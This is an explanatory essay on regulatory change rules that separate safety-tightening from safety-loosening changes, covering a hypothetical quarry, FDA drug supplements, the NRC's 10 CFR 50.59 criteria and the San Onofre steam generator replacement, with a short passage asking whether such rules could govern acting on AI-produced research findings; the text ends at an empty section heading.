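# Change rules that require prior approval only when safety would be reduced

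## How change rules sort tightening from loosening

A change rule is the part of a licence, permit or regulation that governs what the holder may alter after the regulator has approved it. Nuclear plant operators, drug manufacturers, chemical companies and banks all work under such rules. A safeguard is any measure, limit, test or warning kept in place to prevent harm. A tightening change adds or strengthens a safeguard or lowers the assessed risk, while a loosening change removes or weakens a safeguard or raises the assessed risk. Several change rules let the holder add or strengthen a safeguard at once but require permission before weakening one. Regulators seldom apply this unequal treatment in its pure form, and some well-known rules treat tightening and loosening more evenly than their reputation suggests.

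The running example is an invented quarry whose operating permit limits speed on the haul road to 20 miles an hour. The site manager may lower the limit to 15 whenever she likes, but she needs the inspector's permission to raise it to 25.

### The baseline

The inspector who approved the quarry approved one particular arrangement: a speed of 20 miles an hour, trucks of a known weight, a blind bend beside the canteen, and a calculation that a loaded truck can stop within the distance its driver can see. If the manager changes that arrangement, the approval no longer covers how the quarry operates. Forbidding all change would stop operators from replacing worn equipment, adopting better methods, and correcting mistakes. Regulators instead keep, or make the operator keep, a written record of the safeguards and the justification for each. This record is the baseline against which reviewers judge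 every change.

The justification matters as much as the limit. Suppose the manager buys heavier trucks and leaves the sign at 20. The new trucks need longer to stop, so the calculation behind the limit no longer holds. Only someone with the calculation on file will see that the purchase was a loosening change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addresses this by defining "change" broadly. Under its rule for operating reactors, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), a change includes any alteration that affects an evaluation showing that the plant's equipment will do its job.

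A baseline can also include too much detail, so that minor changes need approval. Reactor developers sometimes put more detail than necessary into the most tightly controlled tier of their design documents, and then needed approval for changes of "minimal safety significance", according to the NRC's account in POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. If the quarry's permit recorded the colour of the canteen door, the manager would have to write to the inspector before changing it.

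Baselines also move as changes are made. The NRC defines an operating reactor's emergency plan as the plan it originally approved plus every later change, including those the operator made on its own authority. Under the same rule, if the quarry manager lowers the limit from 20 to 15 on her own authority, 15 becomes the new baseline, and going back to 20 counts as loosening, which requires approval. A manager who knows this may decide not to try 15 at all. A moving baseline therefore protects improvements once someone has made them, but discourages people from trying them out.

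### Four routes for a change

Prior approval is the slowest route, because the manager applies to raise the limit and waits for the answer. Under notify and proceed, she posts a lower limit the same day and tells the inspector, who may reverse the decision. Some changes need only a record. If she replaces a faded sign with an identical one, she notes it in a log that the inspector reads on his yearly visit. The last route, prohibition, covers changes that no amount of review can allow under this permit. Opening the haul road to public traffic, for example, would turn the quarry into a different undertaking, which needs a new permit.

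The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses all four for drugs already on the market, under a rule in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application). A manufacturer that changes its sterilization method must get approval before distributing the product. One that adds a test to the drug's specification to better assure quality may ship as soon as the FDA receives the notice, although the agency can later disapprove the change and order distribution to stop. A manufacturer that removes an ingredient affecting only the colour describes the change in its next annual report. For one class of applications, the FDA also bars the holder from using the change procedure to get approval for a different active ingredient.

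Some change rules fall between prior approval and simple notification because they treat the regulator's silence as consent. For changes with a "moderate potential" to harm the product, a drug manufacturer notifies the FDA, waits 30 days, and may then ship unless the agency has objected. One change in this group is clearly a loosening, in which the manufacturer relaxes the acceptable range for a test result, or drops a test, to match an official compendium of drug standards. The NRC has a similar rule for reactors licensed under Part 53, its newer framework. An operator must get approval before reducing a commitment in its quality-assurance programme, but under eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, the NRC treats the change as accepted if 60 days pass without a reply. This is formally prior approval, but if the reviewing office is too busy to reply,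 the operator in effect gives notice and proceeds after two months.

The holder normally chooses the route first, using a quick check called screening. During the 30 days, the FDA can correct a manufacturer's choice by replying that the change needs full approval, but only for changes the manufacturer has sent in.

The FDA's rules for manufacturing changes also depend little on direction, meaning whether a change tightens or loosens controls. The agency sorts changes mainly by whether their potential to harm the product is substantial, moderate or minimal. Some provisions do depend on direction, such as the one for added tests. But adding a step to an aseptic process, which a layman would take for extra care, requires prior approval if it may affect sterility.

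### Why treat the two directions differently

If the manager wrongly lowers the limit to 15, the trucks make fewer trips and the quarry loses some money until someone puts the old sign back. If she wrongly raises it to 25, a driver may hit someone at the bend, and no later correction undoes that. Waiting for the inspector also does more harm when the site really needs a lower limit, because people go on walking past trucks that are moving too fast while he considers it. If he is considering a higher limit that would have been harmless, the quarry only forgoes a few loads.

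This reasoning appears explicitly in American nuclear regulation. The NRC commits to being "particularly sensitive" to licence amendments with irreversible consequences, such as a significant increase in effluent, according to federal regulations reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. This is only partial support, because the commitment covers how the NRC weighs a request it has received and does not specify which changes the operator must submit.

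The rest of the argument concerns reviewers' time, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed change is a mistake, *q* the chance that a reviewer would catch the mistake, and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Reviewing the change in advance saves, on average, *p* × *q* × *L*. It costs an amount *C*, made up of the reviewer's hours and the delay. Prior approval pays when

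*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Take invented figures for the quarry. One proposal in twenty is a mistake, the inspector catches half of the mistakes, and a review costs $1,500 in all. A wrongly raised limit leads to an expected loss of $200,000, so reviewing proposals to raise it saves $5,000 apiece, well over the cost. A wrongly lowered limit loses $2,000 before someone reverses it, and reviewing proposals to lower it saves $50 apiece. The inspector should spend his day on the former. (The delay to a needed tightening, which the formula puts into *C*, only strengthens the case against reviewing it beforehand.)

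The formula has no term for direction. Direction matters only because loosening changes tend to have a larger *L*, so it is a convenient stand-in for the size of the possible harm. On the same figures, a loosening with an expected loss under $60,000 is not worth reviewing in advance either, which gives a reason for using thresholds.

Reviewers are short of time. The number of manufacturing changes that drug companies submitted to the FDA had been rising for several years when the agency reviewed the types it was receiving and listed some that companies need only include in an annual report, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* (2014) describes. This shortened the queue, but under what the FDA calls a risk-based approach, it chose the changes by type, without regard to whether they tightened or loosened controls.

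### Three assumptions

These rules assume that someone can tell beforehand whether a change will reduce safety. A speed limit is about the easiest case, since everyone agrees that a lower number is stricter, but even there the answer can be unclear. Lowering the limit to 15 may lead impatient drivers to use the unpaved track behind the workshop, where people walk. If the manager fits better brakes and raises the limit to 25 in the same week, one change tightens and the other loosens, and the net effect depends on a calculation. She might also replace the calculation, which regulators call the method of evaluation. Nothing on the road would change, but the file might show more spare margin than the day before.

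The argument also relies on the honesty and competence of whoever classifies the change, usually an employee of the company that gains from a quick answer. Regulators respond by requiring records and later checks. Under Part 53, an operator that changes its emergency plan without prior NRC approval must first complete and keep an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. It must also report the change to the NRC within 30 days after it takes effect. People with no direct responsibility for the emergency programme must review every part of it at least once every 24 months. These are serious obligations, but the outside checks all come after the change, so an honest error in the analysis can go unnoticed until someone reads it carefully.

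Finally, letting tightening through without review makes sense only if tightening is cheap and safe, and regulators do not always believe that it is. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" that must be met before the agency itself may demand changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, is meant to carry that out. The premise is that a late demand for improvement can be very expensive. Tightening can also reduce safety. Under the same proposal, as POWER reports it, emergency measures are to be planned so that they do "more benefit than harm". An evacuation, for example, puts frail people on crowded roads. The NRC wrote the proposal under orders to reform itself and with more generating capacity as a declared aim, so its estimate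 of what caution costs deserves some suspicion, though the point about evacuations does not depend on that estimate.

The cases in the following sections test each of these assumptions. The replacement of steam generators at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, tests whether an operator can tell in advance if a change will raise or lower safety. The case of banks that calculate their own risk tests whether those who sort changes do so in good faith, and the case of drug warnings tests whether an added safeguard can do harm.

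### Direction tests and threshold tests

The direction test determines whether a change counts as tightening or loosening. Some rules use a pure direction test, in which direction alone determines whether a change needs prior approval, so any loosening, however slight, needs it. Part 53 contains several of these tests. A reactor operator needs prior approval to change its emergency plan if the change reduces its capability to perform any emergency planning function, and to change its security plans if the change would decrease their effectiveness.

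A threshold test requires approval only for loosening changes above a certain size. The leading example is the NRC's rule for changes to operating plants, 10 CFR 50.59. Several of its criteria require a licence amendment only when a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. The older criterion was stricter and covered any change by which the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" (NRC 1998). NRC staff suggested the revision to allow minimal increases (NRC 1999). People often cite the rule as a model of one-way caution, but it has let operators make small loosening changes without prior approval for more than a quarter of a century.

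Each kind of test has its own weakness. A pure direction test sends trivial changes to the reviewer. If the quarry has two signs at the same gate and the manager wants to take one down, she must apply because removing it slightly weakens a safeguard. Regulators then write exceptions, which can cover more than trivial changes. For quality-assurance programmes under Part 53, the NRC lists changes that do not count as reductions in commitment. The list includes using generic job titles and switching to a more recent standard that the NRC has approved. As worded, the exception for newer standards applies even if the new standard requires less than the old one.

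A threshold test spares the reviewer from having to consider the second sign, but it permits drift. If the manager can raise the limit by up to one mile an hour without approval, and each raise is measured from the current limit, she can go from 20 to 25 in five steps without the inspector's review, though she would need approval to do it in one. A pure direction test would require approval for the first raise, to 21. A regulator can prevent drift under a threshold test by measuring every change from the limit the inspector last approved, or by capping the total increase. Both remedies require someone to keep the old record as well as the current one.

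### The question for AI research

AI systems now produce research results faster than people can read them, and some of those results imply that a precaution is unnecessary, for example that a test before release adds nothing or that a limit could be higher without harm. An AI-produced finding, meaning a research result whose experiments or analysis were mostly done by an AI system, changes a safeguard only when somebody acts on it. If nobody can check all the findings first, an obvious way to limit the checking is a change rule that lets people act at once on a finding that supports an extra precaution, but requires a human reviewer to approve any finding before someone uses it to drop one. Whether that would work depends on the same three assumptions as at the quarry, but the conditions are harder here because a finding's direction is seldom as plain as a number on a sign, and another AI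 system may well be doing the sorting.

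## Nuclear plant changes under 10 CFR 50.59

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors before the NRC, wrote 10 CFR 50.59 in 1962 so that operators of licensed plants could alter them without applying for permission every time. The commission revised the rule in 1968, and the NRC replaced its criteria in 1999. The 1999 criteria were unchanged in the eCFR as of July 2026.

According to NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), operators must evaluate how a proposed change affects the plant's licensing basis, and must obtain prior approval if it could affect the NRC's reasons for issuing the licence. Even a safe change can therefore need approval, because the NRC wants to confirm for itself that its reasons still hold. Operators misunderstood this for years, which was one reason the NRC revised the rule in 1999.

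### The safety analysis report as baseline

An applicant for an operating licence submits a final safety analysis report, which becomes the baseline for judging later changes. It describes the plant and the function and limits of each system, and analyses how the plant would respond to a set of accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe. To be conservative, engineers typically assume that instruments read at the worst end of their error and that the most damaging single equipment failure happens at the same time as the accident. According to the NRC's 1998 proposal to revise the rule, NRC staff review the report, sometimes recalculate the radiation doses from accidents, and record why they accept each analysis.

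The operator updates the plant's safety analysis report periodically. When it evaluates a new change, it must treat the report as including every change it has made since the last update. It therefore compares the new change with the plant as currently documented, which may differ considerably from the plant the NRC first licensed.

This baseline leaves out some of what the NRC relied on. Commenters on the 1998 proposal asked the agency to include its staff's safety evaluations and the separate commitments operators had made to it, but the NRC refused, according to its 1999 notice of the final rule. Yet in its 2001 inspection guidance, the agency told inspectors that an adequate evaluation often requires an operator to consult such documents. An operator who reads only the safety analysis report can meet the rule's literal requirements and still miss the reason for a safeguard.

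The NRC also refused to extend the new flexibility to gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium. Their safety reports contained much less design information than a reactor's, and the agency concluded that a change process is only as good as people's understanding of the equipment's design. This seems right, and it applies to any rule of this type.

### What counts as a change, and how operators screen it

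The NRC first proposed to define "change" as any modification, addition or removal. Commenters objected that even a trivial addition would then need an evaluation. In the final rule, the agency limited the term to alterations that affect a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will be achieved.

An operator has to trace a change's effects beyond the part being changed. A safety analysis report will describe a pump but may not mention its bearings, so an operator who changes the bearings must work out whether the pump still performs as described. The NRC warned its inspectors in 2001 that an operator who only searches the report for a word may miss such indirect effects.

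Maintenance is not a change if the plant returns to the same configuration afterwards. But the NRC observed in 1999 that it could see no difference in effect between taking a component out of service for a long time and removing it from the plant. An operator who expects a temporary alteration to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power must review it under 50.59, even if the alteration supports maintenance.

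Next, the operator screens the change by deciding whether it has an adverse effect on a design function, for example by making equipment less capable or less reliable. If the change has no effect, or only good ones, the operator may go ahead without a full evaluation. Most tightening changes leave the process at this point. If the operator cannot rule out an adverse effect, it must carry out the evaluation.

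The NRC requires operators to review each change separately unless the changes are interdependent, meaning that one makes the other necessary. Operators therefore may not use a tightening change to offset an unrelated loosening one. Suppose a quarry manager fits better brakes to her trucks and raises the speed limit in the same week. She would have to judge the higher limit by itself, because trucks with better brakes can still run at the old limit. If she bought trucks too wide for a bend, widening the bend would count as part of the same change.

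### Technical specifications and the eight criteria

Whatever the screening shows, the operator must check whether the change requires altering the technical specifications. These are the limits of most immediate importance to public safety, such as the settings at which protective systems act and the equipment that must be working for the reactor to run. They are part of the licence, so any alteration needs a licence amendment, whether it tightens or loosens a limit. An operator who needs an amendment for this reason can skip the eight criteria.

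For every other change that reaches the evaluation, the operator must seek an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident analysed in the safety analysis report more frequent, by more than a minimal amount;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more likely, by more than a minimal amount;
3. increase the radiation dose from an analysed accident by more than a minimal amount;
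4. increase the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction by more than a minimal amount;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not analyse;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction whose result the report does not analyse;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding of the fuel, the reactor coolant system or the containment building;
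8. depart from a method of evaluation described in the report, which a later section treats.

A change that meets any one of these criteria needs prior approval, even if it improves safety in another respect. For example, a change that makes an accident less harmful but noticeably more frequent still needs approval.

For the two criteria on frequency and likelihood, the NRC looks for an increase that an engineer can discern and attribute to the change, and it does not require calculations. Safety analysis reports usually sort accidents into broad frequency classes, such as those expected about once a year and those not expected during the life of the plant. An increase that moves an accident into a more frequent class is always more than minimal, but an increase within the same class may be too. If an operator replaces a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one, the increase in the likelihood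 of malfunction is generally minimal as long as the new valve meets the requirements for quality and backup power. If the operator breaks a commitment to keep two sets of equipment separate, the increase is more than minimal.

Some commenters found this vague and asked for numerical thresholds, suggesting those the NRC already used for core damage frequency when it reviewed proposed changes itself. The NRC declined because 50.59 deals with accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, while those thresholds also include more severe ones. Its July 2026 proposal would reverse that position and let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*.

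### How large a minimal increase can be

For doses the NRC did give a number. An increase is minimal if it uses no more than a tenth of the margin that remains between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. In symbols, a change passes if

*new dose* ≤ *old dose* + 0.1 × (*limit* − *old dose*).

Suppose an operator calculates that a certain accident would expose a person at the site boundary to 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 25 rem. The operator may use up to a tenth of the remaining 15 rem margin, or 1.5 rem, without an amendment. It may therefore make a change that raises the dose to 11.5 rem, but needs an amendment for one that raises it to 12 rem.

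For some accidents, the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to review applications, contains a guideline stricter than the regulatory limit. An operator also needs approval to exceed that guideline. For a ruptured steam generator tube, it is generally a tenth of the limit. The example therefore applies only to an accident that has no guideline, or one above 11.5 rem. The NRC also treats differences of about 0.1 rem as calculation error, so an operator already above a guideline may make a change that adds that much without approval.

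The 1999 notice contains several worked cases. The table gives four of them, with the largest increase that both ceilings allow.

| Accident and dose | Before (rem) | After (rem) | Regulatory limit | Review plan guideline | Largest increase allowed | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling accident, thyroid | 50 | 70 | 300 | 75 | 25 | No |
| Fuel handling accident, thyroid | 25 | 65 | 300 | 75 | 27.5 | Yes |
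| Steam generator tube rupture, thyroid | 25 | 29 | 300 | 30 | 5 | No |
| Loss of coolant, control room staff | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | none | 0.1 | Yes |

In the two fuel handling cases, the plant that ends at 70 rem needs no approval, but the plant that ends at 65 rem does. The NRC looks at the size of the increase, because a large one suggests that the plant has departed from the analysis NRC staff accepted. A rule based only on the final level of risk would have required approval for the 70 rem plant instead, or for neither.

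Because the allowance shrinks as the dose approaches the limit, repeated small changes never reach the limit, but they can use up much of the margin. After *n* successive changes, each as large as the rule allows, the plant in the first example has 15 × 0.9ⁿ rem of margin left. Seven such changes would raise the dose from 10 rem to about 17.8, more than half of the way to the limit, and the operator would not have needed approval for any of them. A single change of that size would need an amendment, but the formula doesn't trigger NRC review of the accumulated increase.

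In 1998 the NRC proposed that operators describe, in each update of the safety analysis report, how every change had affected the probability and consequences of accidents, so that its staff could follow the cumulative effect. Many commenters called this burdensome, and the NRC dropped it, partly because operators already had to include new dose calculations in their updates. That reasoning is fair for doses, which anyone can compare between two editions of a report, but weaker for frequency and likelihood, because an engineer can judge an increase to be minimal without producing a figure that can be added to others.

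The formula also penalises improvement, as the quarry's moving baseline does. If the same operator installs a better filter and cuts the dose from 10 rem to 5, the margin becomes 20 rem. The operator may then raise the dose by only a tenth of that margin, to 7 rem, without approval, although the NRC had accepted 10. Commenters complained about this during the rulemaking, but in the final version the NRC still measured from the current calculated dose.

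### Why the NRC gave up the older test

Under the 1968 wording, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". NRC staff concluded in 1997 draft guidance that, on a plain reading, this required approval whenever it was uncertain whether there was an increase. On that reading, operators had to prove that no increase was possible, even when nobody had reason to expect one, and many unimportant changes would have gone to the NRC. In 1998 the agency acknowledged that too strict a test would divert its staff as well as the operators'.

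Most operators had not been reading the rule that way. A 1989 industry guide contained a looser interpretation, which the NRC for years neither endorsed nor rejected. The agency thought the guide's process was generally sound but could not reconcile parts of it with the rule's wording. These differences in interpretation contributed to disputed inspection and enforcement findings. The 1997 draft guidance met strong opposition. The NRC decided that some of the problems came from the rule's wording and that guidance could not fix them.

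The rule's earlier wording caused other problems. It called changes that needed approval "unreviewed safety questions", and some operators reasoned that a change they had found to be safe raised no safety question and did not need to be submitted. The NRC deleted the term. Operators and the agency also disagreed about whether revising a calculation without altering the hardware counted as a change. An older criterion required approval for any reduction in the "margin of safety", but the rule did not define the phrase, which led to conflicting interpretations. The NRC replaced that criterion with the criteria on barrier limits and methods of evaluation.

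The NRC began rethinking the rule partly because of its work on whether plants still matched their safety analysis reports. Where it found a mismatch, it sometimes treated the difference as a change that the operator had made without evaluating it, and issued a violation. The agency called these "de facto" changes. An operator cannot get prior approval for something that has already happened, so the NRC's approval applies to the operator's plan to resolve the mismatch, either by restoring the plant or by revising the report.

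The NRC's main argument for the "more than a minimal increase" standard was based on how it had originally licensed the plants. Its staff had sorted accidents into broad frequency classes and assumed equipment failures without estimating how likely they were, so an increase too small to show up in that kind of review could not have changed its conclusion. Dose limits were also already cautious. The argument is persuasive for a single change, because the NRC would have issued the same licence to the slightly altered plant, but less so for a long series of changes, because each one starts from the result of the last and the NRC never considered the plant at the end of the series.

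The agency also wanted "minimal" to mean well short of "significant", a word that matters when the public asks for a hearing. In 1998 it proposed three definitions for dose increases: a flat allowance of 0.5 rem, a set of bands that narrowed near the limit, and a tenth of the remaining margin. In the example above, the flat allowance would have let the operator go to 10.5 rem. Most commenters preferred the tenth. Others suggested a fifth of the margin, which would have allowed 13 rem, or wanted to allow any increase up to the limit. The NRC rejected this last idea because it could no longer have checked an operator's review before the change took effect.

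The revision also changed what an operator must do when it is unsure. An operator who could not rule out a new type of accident used to have to apply for approval, but now has to apply only if it can reasonably conclude that the change would create one. Similarly, if the uncertainty is too great to reasonably conclude that the frequency of accidents has risen, the operator may treat it as unchanged. Doubt at the screening stage still leads to a full evaluation, but if doubt remains in that evaluation, the operator may now be able to proceed without approval. I think this matters more than the tenth-of-margin formula, which at least limits the increase, because large uncertainty can hide a large increase as easily as a small one.

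Most of the 60 organisations and individuals who commented on the proposal were from the industry, including 35 utilities with power reactors. Six were private individuals. Forty endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, which also suggested the idea behind the criterion on barrier limits. The NRC kept control over methods of evaluation despite several objections, but it chose the looser option on cumulative reporting. It also announced that it would not penalise operators for past changes that broke the old rule if they would have satisfied the new one. In November 2000 the NRC endorsed the NEI's revised handbook, NEI 96-07, as an acceptable way to comply, and most operators base their procedures on it.

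### Where direction does not decide

Three of the criteria can require approval even for a change meant to improve safety. The clearest example is the criterion on barrier limits, which requires approval for a change that would cause a limit to be exceeded or altered. The NRC explained in 1999 that altering such a limit "even in the conservative direction" is so basic a change to the design that its staff should review it first. An operator would therefore need approval to adopt a stricter design pressure for the containment building.

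The criteria on new kinds of accident and new results of malfunction apply whatever the purpose of the change. A new way for a pump to fail does not matter under the sixth criterion if the safety analysis report already covers the effects of that pump failing, and an accident that could happen only after several independent failures does not count as a new type. A new safeguard can still create a new hazard. The NRC gives an example involving its rule that plants must be able to cope with a station blackout, the loss of both off-site power and the plant's own emergency AC supply. An operator might comply by connecting an extra diesel generator to the circuits that feed its safety equipment. Although the generator is meant to reduce risk and the NRC asked for the improvement, the operator must still evaluate the connection, because it could make the safety circuits more likely to fail. If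 the increase is more than minimal, the operator must apply for an amendment.

An operator can make some changes without prior approval even though they are quite visibly a loosening. In one of the NRC's examples, a safety analysis report states that backup pumps will deliver 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators after an accident, but tests show that they can deliver only 500. The operator repeats its safety analysis by the same method, finds that 500 is enough to keep every barrier within its limits, leaves the pumps alone and changes the figure in the report. Provided no other criterion applies, it needs no approval for this, or even for installing new pumps of the lower capacity.

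The plant has lost more than a quarter of the flow that the NRC knew about when it licensed the plant, so this is a loosening change by any ordinary standard. The defence is that the extra 200 gallons were never necessary and that the limits on the barriers that protect the public have not changed. That is reasonable if the analysis is right, but the operator's own engineers check the analysis, and they have an incentive to avoid the expense of replacing the pumps.

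### What prior approval involves

An operator who needs approval applies for a licence amendment under 10 CFR 50.90. The NRC must give the public notice of the request and an opportunity to ask for a hearing. How long the operator waits depends on whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration", meaning that it would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident, create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. If it does, the NRC must publish a notice 30 days ahead and complete any hearing before it issues the amendment. If it does not, the NRC may issue the amendment and put it into effect while a hearing request is pending.

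Increases in risk therefore fall into three bands. Operators can make changes that increase risk minimally without NRC approval. The NRC must approve changes with larger increases but need not wait for a hearing, while changes with significant increases must wait for both approval and a hearing. The agency insisted that "minimal" stay substantially below "significant" because, if the two had met, operators could have made changes on their own that Congress wanted the public to be able to contest beforehand.

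Several commenters asked for a simpler form of approval than a licence amendment, such as a letter, for changes that meet one of the criteria but do not change the licence text. The rule had contained a separate "authorization" route until 1974, when the agency abolished it and required licence amendments for all such approvals. In 1999 the NRC declined to bring it back, noting that it had already relaxed the criteria and that the amendment process lets the public take part in the decision.

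When a change needs approval, the operator must get it before putting the change into use, but not always before starting to install it. Some modifications take years to install, and the NRC allows an operator to install and test one while its application is pending, as long as the installation and tests do not themselves need approval. The operator bears the risk of a refusal. An operator that has already paid for the equipment will presumably press its case harder, and a reviewer may find it harder to say no.

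### Records and reports

The operator must explain in writing why each change it evaluates and makes without approval did not need a licence amendment. The NRC does not accept a checklist. The evaluation of a minor change can be short, but an independent reviewer must be able to follow it without asking the author. Operators keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures, tests and experiments for five years.

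At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarizes its evaluation. This differs greatly from the FDA's notify-and-proceed practice, because a change may have been in place for nearly two years before the NRC receives a summary. NRC inspectors can read the full evaluations at the plant in the meantime, but the rule does not require them to read any particular one.

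The reports also omit changes that operators screened out, so readers cannot use them to work out what share of all changes operators evaluate or how often screening goes wrong. The rule does not require operators to document their screening decisions, although the NRC expects them to keep records under their quality-assurance programmes. If an operator evaluates a change wrongly, an inspector can find and dispute its written argument, but if it wrongly screens the change out, it leaves much less of a record. Even so, the NRC estimated in 1999 that the revised reporting and record-keeping rules would take 2,900 hours per response, or about a year and a half of one person's work.

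### Emergency, security and quality plans

Section 50.59 does not apply where another regulation contains more specific criteria for a type of change. The most important of these criteria are in section 50.54, and most of that section's paragraphs are conditions of every power reactor's operating licence (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Paragraph (q) covers emergency plans, (p) security plans, and (a) quality-assurance programmes. The operator may change an emergency or security plan without prior approval if the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness, and may change a quality-assurance programme if the change does not reduce the commitments in it. Part 53 applies similar tests to newer reactors.

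These are much closer to pure direction tests, since none of them allows a minimal reduction. An operator may let the calculated dose from an accident rise from 10 rem to 11.5 rem without approval. But it must apply to drop a duty from its emergency plan if that would weaken the plan at all, even if the effect on anyone's dose would be far smaller than 1.5 rem. One likely reason is that a dose has a numerical limit, so an operator can calculate a tenth of the remaining margin, while there is no comparable scale for the effectiveness of an emergency plan.

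The lack of a scale also makes it harder to judge whether a change reduces effectiveness at all. Suppose an operator cuts the number of people on call but trains the rest better. Whether the plan has become less effective depends on whether the better training can make up for the smaller staff. Under 50.59 it could not, because the operator must satisfy each criterion separately. A test of a plan's overall effectiveness leaves more room for argument. The wording in Part 53 narrows that room by referring to the plan's capability to perform *any* emergency planning function, so a gain in one function cannot offset a loss in another.

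Fire protection changes have a separate test. Most operators hold a licence condition that lets them change their fire protection programme without prior approval as long as the change does not adversely affect the plant's ability to shut down safely, and stay shut down, in a fire. Because the test covers only whether that ability is reduced, an operator could weaken protection in a building that has nothing to do with shutting down the reactor, and the change would still pass.

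Operators can also lose the freedom to drop a precaution they adopted voluntarily. A 2005 NRC bulletin on how plants should prepare for attacks and other security events included voluntary protective measures. An operator that wrote such a measure into its emergency plan could not later drop it without NRC approval if doing so would make the plan less effective. NRC (2011) amended the emergency planning rules and made some of the voluntary measures compulsory.

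## The San Onofre steam generator replacement

In a pressurised-water reactor, radioactive water from the core flows through thousands of thin metal tubes inside a steam generator and boils the clean water around them into steam that drives a turbine. The tubes are also a safeguard, because if one breaks, radioactive water gets into the steam, which leaves the containment building. San Onofre, on the Californian coast between Los Angeles and San Diego, had two such reactors, Units 2 and 3, each with two steam generators. Both units were licensed to run until 2022, but their original steam generators were deteriorating and unlikely to last that long.

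### The plan and the new design

In 2004 the plant's operator, Southern California Edison, asked the state's utility regulator to approve a project to replace its steam generators for about $680 million, and hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the four new ones. Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it would install them under 10 CFR 50.59. This was normal practice. Of the 65 American plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under that rule since 1989 and only six after a licence amendment, according to *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014).

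Edison had chosen this route before it had a design to assess. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, later petitioned the NRC over the replacement and pointed out that Edison had asked bidders for generators that would need no amendment. Edison had also required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation justifying the lack of an amendment. The NRC's October 2015 answer to the petition, *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, did not dispute this but held that an operator may design a change to fit the rule.

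The new generators altered the technical specifications, so Edison applied in June 2008 to amend both licences, and the NRC agreed a year later. It is therefore not quite accurate to say, as people often do, that Edison replaced the generators without a licence amendment. The amendments covered the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes and the peak pressure inside the containment building after an accident. They did not lead the NRC to examine the design of the generators in detail.

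The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but they weighed about 24 tons more and held 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tubes were made of a corrosion-resistant alloy, and the bars meant to stop them from vibrating had been redesigned. Industry and media publications called the new generators a "like-for-like" replacement. The NRC uses that term for an identical part, much as chemical plants use "replacement in kind". The NRC staff's study of the case, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), rejected the description and noted that Edison had not treated the generators as identical.

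Sources also differ on when Edison installed the replacement steam generators. The Inspector General's chronology is the most detailed, with work on Unit 2 running from September 2009 to April 2010 and on Unit 3 from October 2010 to February 2011. Dapas and his co-authors give January 2010 and January 2011, which fall within those periods and may mark one stage of the work. The commonly given dates, "2010 and 2011", match the years in which each job ended. Utility Dive, a trade publication, wrote of "2009-2010 retrofits", which omits the last part of the Unit 3 work in 2011.

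### Edison's evaluation

Edison screened the replacement by listing the differences between the old and new generators and answering five questions about them. It decided that three matters needed a full evaluation, all concerning methods of evaluation, such as the computer programs it used to calculate stresses, and that none of the physical differences did. In the full evaluation it therefore marked the first seven of the rule's eight criteria "N/A" and answered only the last, on methods. One of those seven covers changes that make equipment more likely to malfunction, so Edison never had to argue under that criterion that the new tubes were no more likely to fail than the old ones.

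At the Inspector General's request, two NRC branch chiefs with long experience of the rule read the package after the plant had closed. They complained of unsupported general statements, such as Edison's claim that the new materials were "a vast improvement" in resistance to corrosion and wear. They also thought Edison and its contractor had skipped evaluations. Under guidance the NRC had endorsed, a change counts as adverse if the operator has to redo an analysis to show that the equipment still meets its requirements. Edison had redone such analyses but still screened those changes out of evaluation.

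The NRC Office of the Inspector General compared the package with the plant's updated safety analysis report and found at least 14 changed methods of evaluation that the screening did not mention. Edison might have properly screened them out, so this does not prove that any of them needed approval. But Edison did not have to record screened-out changes, so in 2014 the NRC could not tell from its files what had happened.

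### The 2009 inspection

NRC inspectors check each plant's use of 50.59 every three years. A team of three visited San Onofre from 24 August to 4 September 2009, just as work on Unit 2 was about to begin, and included the steam generator package among the 35 items it sampled. The package's lead inspector had joined the NRC straight from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. He recalled spending two or three days on the package, and he and his colleagues found nothing wrong.

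He said he usually searched each chapter of the safety analysis report for "steam generator" and read the results, although the NRC had warned in 2001 that such searches were not enough. When the Inspector General's staff showed him some of the missing methods, he said he would now issue a violation at once if Edison could not justify leaving them out.

More experienced inspectors might not have had time to do better. One of the branch chiefs said the inspection did not allow enough hours for a good review of so large a package. A separate inspection of the replacement work had a budget of 350 hours, only about 60 of them for design. Its March 2010 report relied partly on the 2009 team's finding, so the second clean result was not fully independent of the first.

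### The leak and the closure

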